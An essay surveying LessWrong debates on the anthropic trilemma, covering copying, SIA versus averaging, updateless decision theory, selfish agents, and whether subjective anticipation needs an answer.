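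A commenter compared the copies to a man who knows he is about to have a breakdown, during which he will wrongly believe he is dying and turn down a good trade. He can sensibly pay someone to make the trade for him, and there is nothing wrong with his values. But the man loses knowledge during the breakdown, whereas the waking copies still know everything the player knew about the draw.

The trouble comes from combining SIA with averaging. The copies count all trillion winners when calculating the odds, but the earlier player divides by a trillion when calculating the value. A UDT agent that averages would calculate a value of −1 + 2 × 10⁻⁶ in advance, and every copy would act on that calculation and refuse the dealer's offer.

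One reader also objected that an averager should spend everything on lottery tickets and then die in every branch where they lost, leaving only rich copies. Armstrong answered that he was averaging within each universe, so whether this followed depended on the value he gave to a universe without him. He thought the money pump was the more serious flaw. The reader disagreed because people usually notice that someone is pumping them for money and stop it, but may not recover from acting on a crazy policy.

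The next day Armstrong replaced his intuitions with four axioms:

- A person gets no intrinsic value from having one particular number of copies rather than another.
- There are no preference reversals. The person would not pay now to change a future copy's decision, and a copy would not pay to change the earlier one.
- All copies make the same purely indexical decisions as the original would, such as whether to have chocolate or coffee.
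- No copy has a special intrinsic status.

He again used SIA, on the grounds that someone with a different probability theory could reach the same decisions by adjusting the utilities. For non-indexical utility, suppose there is either one copy or n copies, and Omega speaks to just one of them. If that copy correctly guesses whether there is one copy or n, Omega will do some good in the wider world. SIA multiplies the odds of n copies by n, but Omega would then have only a 1/n chance of picking this particular copy, which divides the odds by n again. The copy therefore has the same odds as the original player. To avoid a preference reversal, it must also value the good deed exactly as the player does, however many copies exist. Non-indexical utility averages in the sense that a meal doesn't become a hundred times more valuable when a hundred copies want everyone fed.

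Each copy also wants chocolate for itself, and will sometimes give up a little of the wider good to get it. The earlier player must approve of this, so the player's utility has to include each copy's chocolate. If a copy valued its own chocolate more than another copy's, it would accept a deal that gave it a tiny amount more and took a larger amount from the other copy. The player, who cares about both, would want it to refuse. To prevent this, all the copies must share one utility function and value each other's chocolate as much as their own.

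Indexical utility must add across copies rather than average. Suppose n extra copies will exist between ten and twenty minutes from now, and someone offers the player a treat immediately or a slightly better one later. The extra copies get nothing. By the axiom about indexical decisions, the player should wait only if they would have waited with no copies around. If utility averaged, a treat eaten while the copies existed would count for only 1/(n + 1) as much, so the player would avoid eating it during those ten minutes, violating the axiom.

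Armstrong admitted that the axiom this step relies on was perhaps a bit strong. Also, only one copy gets the treat in his example. Someone with Dai's intuition could give that treat full value, because nobody else is having the same experience, and still count a hundred identical treats as one. The argument works against dividing by the number of copies, but it doesn't show that the value of duplicated experiences adds up.

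A commenter objected to the conclusion on this point. Suppose a player can have two bars in ten minutes, when ten extra copies will each get two as well, or three bars in twenty minutes, when the copies will be gone. Adding up the bars gives 22 for the earlier treat and 3 for the later one. A player who could choose whether to have the copies made should then give up as many as 18 bars for them, even though they would exist only briefly and have the same experience as the player. The commenter would rather have two bars than one bar and a million such duplicates, and suggested that the theory might apply only when the copies will be made anyway.

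Armstrong told other readers that his axiom about the number of copies meant only that he had no favourite number, such as three or 77, and that it allowed him to get more utility from many happy copies than from a few. He therefore had to accept that duplicates are worth paying for. He also said that if the result seemed wrong, the assumptions were wrong, and that he thought of the axioms as ideals for an AI and humans couldn't follow them.

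Another reader had imagined a man who plans to help a blind neighbour across the street and then joke with a woman whose turn it is to buy the coffee. After he is copied, only one of the copies can do these things. Armstrong thought helping the neighbour was the hardest case, because only the copy who helps gets the warm feeling. He suggested that the other copies could share in the pleasure, and that every copy could take on whatever any of them owed, whether coffee or some other obligation.

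*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma III* returns to the lottery with the new values. Before the draw, Armstrong still won't give up a bar for one copy, or the merged player, to get two after a win. He will give one up if every winning copy gets two, because the expected return is 2 × 10¹²/10⁶, or two million bars. During the trick he accepts the same bet as before, but his earlier self now approves, because a trillion copies each gain a bar in the winning branch. This removes the preference reversal and the money pump.

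Armstrong then asked what these decisions imply about anticipation, and found several descriptions that fit. If the player uses SIA and each copy is responsible only for its own choice, the player doesn't expect to win beforehand, but expects to have won after the copies wake. With SSA instead, the player never expects to have won, but values chocolate more in a world with more copies. The player can also use the objective odds throughout and treat the decision as determining what all the copies do. A bet on winning is then attractive because it would yield a trillion bars, and expectations don't have to change suddenly when the copies wake. Armstrong wrote that no experiment could distinguish these descriptions. He preferred the last, which is close to UDT, because it was the most elegant.

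His answer to the trilemma is that the trick increases the amount of chocolate a win yields but doesn't change the chance of winning. This follows if the copies' pleasures add up. If identical pleasures count only once, the trick achieves nothing, and UDT is equally compatible with that utility function.

### What a selfish agent wants

Armstrong's axioms start with people who want chocolate for themselves and end with copies who are perfectly altruistic towards each other. A selfish agent may not accept that altruism. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* examines a case where a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The problem is how much a selfish agent created this way should pay for a ticket that returns $1 on tails. People often find UDT's answer by asking what the agent would have committed to beforehand, but here nobody existed before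 the toss to make a commitment.

Armstrong proposed treating selfishness as an even mixture of loving one's copy and hating it. If the ticket costs x, a copy that loves the other values tails at 2(1 − x). A copy that hates the other subtracts the other's gain from its own and gets 0. The average is 1 − x, which is just the copy's own gain. On heads there is only one person, who loses x, so the expected value is

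½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x

and the limit is $1/2, the same as for an average utilitarian. The mixture successfully removes the other copy's interests. It also assumes that a person created on tails should care about whoever would have existed on heads, and as Armstrong's Snow White example showed, the price rises to 2/3 for someone who cares only about their own body.

A commenter pointed out that a selfish person and an average utilitarian can disagree when copies have different fates. An average utilitarian would feed one copy to alligators if the others gained enough, since the dead copy no longer lowers the average. A selfish person would strongly dislike this plan because they would have some chance of being that copy.

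Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three designs for a selfish agent. The agent might value its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its future inputs and acts to get the ones it scores highest. It might have a fixed utility function over the whole world, as UDT requires, with a detailed description of itself written in when it was created. Or it might start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

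Agents that value their own perceptions, or narrow their concern as they make observations, refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and so would want to change themselves in advance. In the comments, Dai gave a simpler example. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, because both copies will be its future selves. Afterwards, that copy takes the one unit for itself. The egoist would therefore prefer to become a different kind of agent before the copying starts.

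An agent with a fixed self-description avoids this conflict. If the description fits both copies, the agent values both and gives away the two units. But Dai thought humans can't be built this way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov replied that a pointer might be enough. A number stored in a computer's memory can refer to a position in a file without describing the contents, as long as it stays on the same computer. A pointer like this would explain how someone can care about "this person" without a description, but copying the person also copies the pointer, and each copy's pointer then refers to a different body.

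Dai suggested that people may be selfish because they are, or once were, agents of the kinds that want to change themselves. An AI in that position would freeze its current values. A person might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern had been a mistake, and rewind their values to an earlier state. Someone who rewinds to before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai also considered that people might keep the inconsistent decision theory if they value having one that isn't too alien to them. He didn't know which option was right, and concluded that selfishness might raise as many philosophical difficulties as altruism.

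Dai returned to the question in 2024, in comments on a post by Anthony DiGiovanni that defended updating on anthropic evidence. He argued that agents who expect their future selves to act against their present preferences have a reason to become updateless and give up indexical values. Most decision-makers in the universe will probably descend from agents who did so, and Dai found it strange that anthropic updating could be correct if almost nobody would do it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents are bound by their predecessors' choices, and that he had no such predecessor.

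Dai then asked which prior a person should go back to. Someone might resolve today that, if they ever decide updatelessness is correct, they will adopt the prior they have now. If they later do decide that, they could reason that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen had they known about the idea, and go back to the prior they had then instead. DiGiovanni saw no mistake for the present person to correct. Dai said he was still in essentially the same position as when he wrote about selfish values.

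## Does "what will I see next?" still need an answer?

Someone could choose a prior, decide how much each copy counts, and still want to know what is about to happen to them. Yudkowsky raised this in the comments on his own post. Dai had said that people couldn't switch to UDT until they could translate their preferences into its terms. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't want to translate his preferences at all, because he could use UDT to decide what to do but not to predict what he would see.

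### Expectations and impossible worlds

Part of his complaint was that UDT, as he understood it, keeps some weight on logical impossibilities even after the agent knows they are impossible. He wrote that UDT still gives weight to 2 + 2 = 5, although he will never see that happen.

Problems like counterfactual mugging can require an agent to care about impossible worlds. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit would want to commit to paying. To keep to that policy after calculating the digit, the agent has to still care about a world where the digit is different, even though no such world could exist.

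Dai answered that in his version of UDT, an agent should update on its own computations but not on input from outside. Once it has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4, it drops the alternative, but after seeing a coin land heads it still takes into account the world where the coin landed tails. This deals with the arithmetic but doesn't supply a forecast. In ordinary cases the agent can easily calculate one. To forecast whether a second look at the coin will also show heads, it divides the total weight of the histories in which it sees heads both times by the total weight of those in which it sees heads the first time. But if a history contains a trillion copies of the agent who see different things, the agent must first decide how to count them, which is the original problem.

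Dai also asked why the missing forecast mattered so much to Yudkowsky, who mainly wanted a decision theory for programming a "friendly" AI, meaning an AI that would reliably act for humanity's good. If the AI knows what to do, it may not need to anticipate anything. Another commenter said that anticipation, like excitement and fear, is a part of human experience that decision theory can do without. Yudkowsky was not convinced that discovering that pi is greater than three is merely part of human experience.

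Nesov answered that the world should use UDT, but people needn't. In a game, a strategy gives a response to every possible move, while a play is the sequence of moves that actually happens. UDT chooses strategies, so its choice doesn't depend on any particular observation. People and what they see are part of plays. An AI running UDT would look after people's anticipation as it would their excitement, by making sure their past and future selves fit together well. Dai told Nesov that he found this hard to follow and couldn't see how it answered Yudkowsky. The distinction explains why updating could be wrong for someone choosing a strategy and right for someone in the middle of a game, but a player who is about to be copied still doesn't know what to expect.

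Anticipation also has a practical use, which UDT would have to replace. A commenter pointed out that an AI needs to know what is likely to happen soon, or it might spend its time on the implications of the Loch Ness monster while an asteroid approaches. The reply was that efficiency could wait until someone knew what the ideal agent should compute. In a later discussion, another commenter proposed measuring anticipation of an observation by the total weight of the possible worlds that the agent could control after making that observation. The agent could then plan most carefully for the situations where its choices matter most. In Yudkowsky's lottery, this gives "You won!" a weight of one in a billion, because the copies add nothing to the weight of the world they live in. That may be the right number for planning, but it measures the agent's influence and so doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question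 about experience.

### The losing ticket

Yudkowsky's other objection was aimed at everyone who thought that personal continuity was a matter of what one cares about. It can be set out like this:

1. A person can resolve to care only about future selves who win the lottery, and to call only those selves "me".
2. The next day, the person will almost certainly be looking at a losing ticket anyway.
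3. The resolution therefore made no difference to what they saw.
4. If what people see next doesn't depend on what they care about, something else must fix it.

He concluded that there is a rule about what people see next, and he wanted to know how it works. A prior over histories and a utility function contain no such rule. He expected people to reply that he was still judging the result by the old definition of "I", but he thought there was more to it.

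In an ordinary lottery with a single outcome, the second premise needs no separate rule about experience. Nearly all of the prior's weight is on histories in which the ticket loses, and the player in those histories reads a losing number. The argument works only when winners and losers both exist. Yudkowsky therefore relied on quantum mechanics, where physics seems to determine how much of a person goes into each branch. Someone who redefines their utility function to care only about the branch where a coin lands heads doesn't move all of their measure into that branch. But Yudkowsky had no such rule for copies made on an ordinary computer.

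Some readers thought there was nothing to explain. One wrote that there is a Yudkowsky pattern now and another a moment later, and that a few instances of the later pattern are in worlds where they won the lottery. Another commenter compared this to saying, in the dispute over free will, that physical causes govern the brain. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what a brain does when it makes a choice, or why people dislike the idea that causes are responsible.

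A more careful reply argued that you don't want to jump off the cliff because, among all the bodies that will exist in five minutes, you care especially about one, which is causally connected to you in a certain way. Natural selection probably fixed which kind of connection matters to you, so you can't change it by resolving to. The commenter asked how your experience would differ if nothing more were involved, and what you would lose by talking only about future systems connected to you in that way.

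This reply undermines the first premise, since people may be unable to make the resolution. Yudkowsky could concede that but point out that if an engineer rebuilt someone's mind to care only about winners, that person would still usually be holding a losing ticket. Natural selection also could not have settled how people should divide their anticipation among copies, because none of our ancestors were copied. Another commenter imagined an organism that had evolved while routinely splitting, merging and betting on lotteries, and thought it would price a side bet at the normal odds. As with the lottery player's side bets, those odds are right only if each world has one payout.

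The causal account can still describe what each winner and each loser will see, but it doesn't explain why a person should expect to be a typical one.

### Would repeated copying settle it?

A LessWrong post tried to replace anticipation with trade-offs, such as how many chocolate bars a future self would have to receive for you to give up one now. A commenter objected that UDT mostly hides the problem, and that some anthropic questions must have definite answers. Their reasoning was that if you take part in many copying experiments, you will remember how often each result occurred, and the proportion should approach some limit. The commenter asked whether that limit depends on the thickness of the silicon in the computers or on the algorithms running in people's brains.

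Dai replied that an outside observer can already say which people will remember which frequencies, and asked what experiment could reveal anything more. He then described a case where remembered frequencies are a bad guide to action. In each round, a person called A0 is copied twice, producing B0 and C0. All three guess "A" or "not A" without knowing their own labels. They then learn their labels, and each is copied once more, producing A1, B1 and C1. Each of these new copies gets a cake if the person it was copied from guessed correctly. Dai gave the cake to the new copies so that A0 wouldn't get sick of it. Everyone except A0 is then deleted, and A0 goes on to the next round.

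A0 has been told "A" every time, so the frequency of A in A0's memory is 1. But if all three always guess "not A", two copies get cake in each round, compared with only one if they always guess "A".

The commenter said that killing observers to change the frequency is cheating. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows you the result, kills you if it is heads and repeats the experiment if it is tails. The survivors remember mostly tails, but before each toss you would surely be right to give heads a 50% chance. If the dead could be revived and polled too, the result would be different.

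Dai thought that in his own case it wouldn't be, if one averaged the frequencies that people remembered. He was right. A copy who was told "B" and deleted in round k had been told "A" in the previous k − 1 rounds, so the average remembered frequency of "A" also approaches 1 over many rounds. The commenter preferred to count each time someone learns a label, and one third of those labels are "A". Dividing a fixed weight equally at each copying also gives one third.

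One third is also the probability that would lead a player to guess "not A". Dai's experiment therefore shows that a survivor's memories can mislead, but it doesn't show that there is no correct frequency. However, the commenter's two methods agree only because the copying is symmetrical, and they disagree when copies are made one at a time, as in rwallace's story. Running the experiment can't show which method is correct, because all the copies will have exactly the memories that an outside observer predicted.

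Another participant denied that repeated copying would produce a single frequency, and said that different copies would remember different frequencies and a few would see secret messages in Morse code. The first commenter replied that a coin toss also splits observers under many-worlds, yet people see fairly stable frequencies. The other participant explained this stability by saying that orderly experiences have a high probability under one's prior, and that reality just is what one ought to expect.

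The commenter then asked where this prior is. If it is part of a person's brain, they should be able to win the lottery by adjusting their brain. If it belongs to the universe, it seems to be a new name for "reality fluid", a substance that makes some experiences more real than others. The prior's defender replied that it is a norm, like morality. It is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from human knowledge, so changing someone's brain wouldn't change it. This avoids the lottery problem, but he admitted that it explains little so far. He also thought that explaining how people learn from observation would mean facing problems that UDT had avoided by not treating observations as knowledge.

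Another LessWrong discussion gave a more practical answer to the question of how to tell an orderly universe from a chaotic one without anticipation. The answer was to assume that the universe is orderly, because no plan would work in a chaotic one. A UDT agent could accept this, since its choices make no difference in chaotic worlds. This is a good reason to plan for order, but it doesn't explain why people keep finding order.

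### Explaining why the question feels unavoidable

Sotala (2013), in *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity*, took up the task that the free will comparison had set. He thought earlier replies had tried to solve the trilemma with decision theory without explaining why subjective expectation seems so fundamental. He suggested that humans have two overlapping systems for making decisions. The older one resembles a simple reinforcement learner, which repeats whatever brings it rewards, and works by predicting what this organism will experience. The newer one reasons with abstract models of the world. In his account, evolution left the older system mostly in charge because abstract reasoning easily goes wrong, and the older system can't work without some idea of who "I" am. A reader summarised the proposal by saying that if you add a planner to a reinforcement learner,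 the planner has to tag one object in its model as "self".

On Sotala's account, if Yudkowsky did manage to care only about the copies who won the lottery, the losing copies would wake with a goal system that no longer applied to them. Sotala expected them to fall back on the last version that had worked, and to experience this as dismay that the plan had failed. As evidence that the sense of self is hard to remove, he quoted a friend who had meditated until he could switch off the feeling of being someone who experiences things, or attach it to a nearby flower vase, but the feeling came back. One friend's report is weak evidence, and the friend said that he might be making some of it up.

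Sotala explains why the losers are upset better than he explains why they see a losing number. On his account, they are upset because their brains rebuild an ordinary self, but they would see the losing number whether or not that happened. One of his readers noticed a similar gap in another comment, which treated expectation as a kind of love for one's future selves. The reader said this addressed what to care about, when Yudkowsky had asked what to expect. The commenter replied that someone about to make 100 copies should expect 100 future versions of themselves to exist, and that asking which one they will be is nonsense.

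People might be able to stop relying on anticipation even if they can't stop feeling it. Dai had suggested that a UDT agent could run computations on the side to produce feelings of anticipation and continuity. A commenter on *Anticipation vs Faith* found this easy to accept, and compared it to enjoying making a choice while regarding the choice as a fiction. Dai admitted he probably wouldn't want to give up his own thread of experience either. His other idea was to make a copy of himself that would switch to UDT, then give it most of his resources and live under its protection.

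### Refusing to give a number

The LessWrong writer dadadarren argues that there is no probability of being a particular copy, even for someone who knows exactly how the copying works. "I" refers to whoever has this perspective, and nobody can identify that person from an outside description of the world. On this view, Yudkowsky's puzzle goes wrong before the lottery begins, because it assumes that such probabilities exist. If one future self will see red and another green, there is no reason to assign 50%, or any other probability, to seeing red.

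Another user, avturchin, objected that this makes planning impossible. avturchin argued that either everyone who will remember being you is your future self, and you can calculate how many there are of each kind, or none of them is you and you have nobody to plan for. dadadarren accepted that they are all future selves but denied that this gives you a probability of being any particular one. On dadadarren's view, you can do what is best for all of them if a choice affects them in the same way, but there is no rational way to choose selfishly if their interests conflict.

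This fits Jones and Müller's finding that any probability is compatible with what an outside observer can measure. It is also a more limited view than denying that people have a future. But the person in Dai's example, who will be tortured in an hour and could make 99 copies first, can't use it to decide whether copying is in their own interest.

### Keeping beliefs apart from choices

Some philosophers want to use probabilities for beliefs and a different theory for choices. Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, accepts that SIA can lead an agent to act against its own earlier plans. He advises anyone worried about this to choose updatelessly, but not to throw out epistemology. People who are selfish, or who reject UDT, can still wonder whether the universe is infinite or whether humanity will end soon. They want to know what their evidence shows, and hearing that the question disappears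 if they adopt certain values doesn't help them.

Carlsmith reports that the researcher Carl Shulman compared someone who argues for SIA but then acts like an updateless believer in SSA to a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy. Carlsmith allows that this criticism might be correct.

DiGiovanni's 2024 post, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, goes further and defends updating when making choices too. It combines SIA or a version of SSA with evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Critics object that this combination loses money. In an example adapted from the philosopher R. A. Briggs, with its small margin set at $1, Sleeping Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that pays her $17 on heads and costs her $14 on tails. At each waking, she can take another bet that costs her $19 on heads and pays her $6 on tails.

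The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1.50. When Beauty wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3, and under EDT she assumes that if she accepts now, she also accepts at any other waking. The second bet then seems to be worth

⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 19 ≈ $1.67

so she takes it. On heads she wins 17 and loses 19. On tails she loses 14 and wins 12. She is down $2 either way.

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she no longer has her Sunday point of view when she wakes, and she should act on what she believes then. He rejects Dai's demand that beliefs be useful for making decisions. Someone who made only one choice in their whole life would face no series of bets, and he doubts that such a person should give up on having justified beliefs. He also finds it strange that how much people update should depend on whether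 they are altruistic or which decision theory they accept, when the update is supposed to be about how the world is.

That last argument is a strong one against inferring beliefs from betting behaviour. The reply about Beauty's losses won't persuade people who already think that a policy should look good in advance, and DiGiovanni concedes that he can't call them wrong. His theory also covers only which world one is in, given what one observes now. Under it, a lottery player who has just woken can be 99.9% confident of having won, but it has no rule for what the player should expect, before the copying, to see next.

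### What the participants think now

When asked in 2013 whether his views had changed, Yudkowsky said he was slowly coming to suspect that a computer made of twice as much material might contain twice as much person, though he wasn't yet convinced. Like the commenter with the sliced computer, he saw no exact point at which one causal process becomes two, and he also saw a similarity to the Born rule. He added that this wasn't an update on the trilemma itself.

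If he is right, the trillion winners do have a trillion times the weight. Merging the copies by switching off all but one machine destroys the extra weight, but joining all the machines into one enormously thick computer keeps it, and the player stays 99.9% likely to have won. A commenter in 2009 had already suggested skipping the merge and spending the prize money on running the copies in lockstep forever, which would give the player the psychic powers that Yudkowsky didn't want to accept.

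One reader objected to the 2013 suggestion, arguing that nothing stored in a program could register how much material it was running on, so the person inside could never notice the difference. Another wondered whether the same reasoning would make one copy equivalent to none, since an abstract computation can't register whether anyone is running it. When asked whether a mind on a mechanical computer, with its data in the positions of rods, would be more of a person than one scattered across a computer's memory, Yudkowsky said he had no idea.

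Twelve years after the original post, Dai said he knew of no significant progress on the problem. He had mostly given up working on it, as he had with most philosophical problems like it, because progress was slow and he thought it more useful to help secure a future in which people could keep working on them. He had the impression that other LessWrong members had lost interest too, perhaps for similar reasons.

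In another exchange, a commenter offered Dai a way to reconcile subjective anticipation with UDT, but admitted that it was hard to justify and was just the only one they could see. Dai asked whether the answer would change from moment to moment as a person considered different decisions, and what it would be for someone only thinking about philosophy. He has also written that he is very confused about how to apply UDT and related theories in practice, and mostly relies on standard game theory and common-sense ethics. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether people need to understand how philosophy makes progress before they can trust AI systems with questions about the long-run future.
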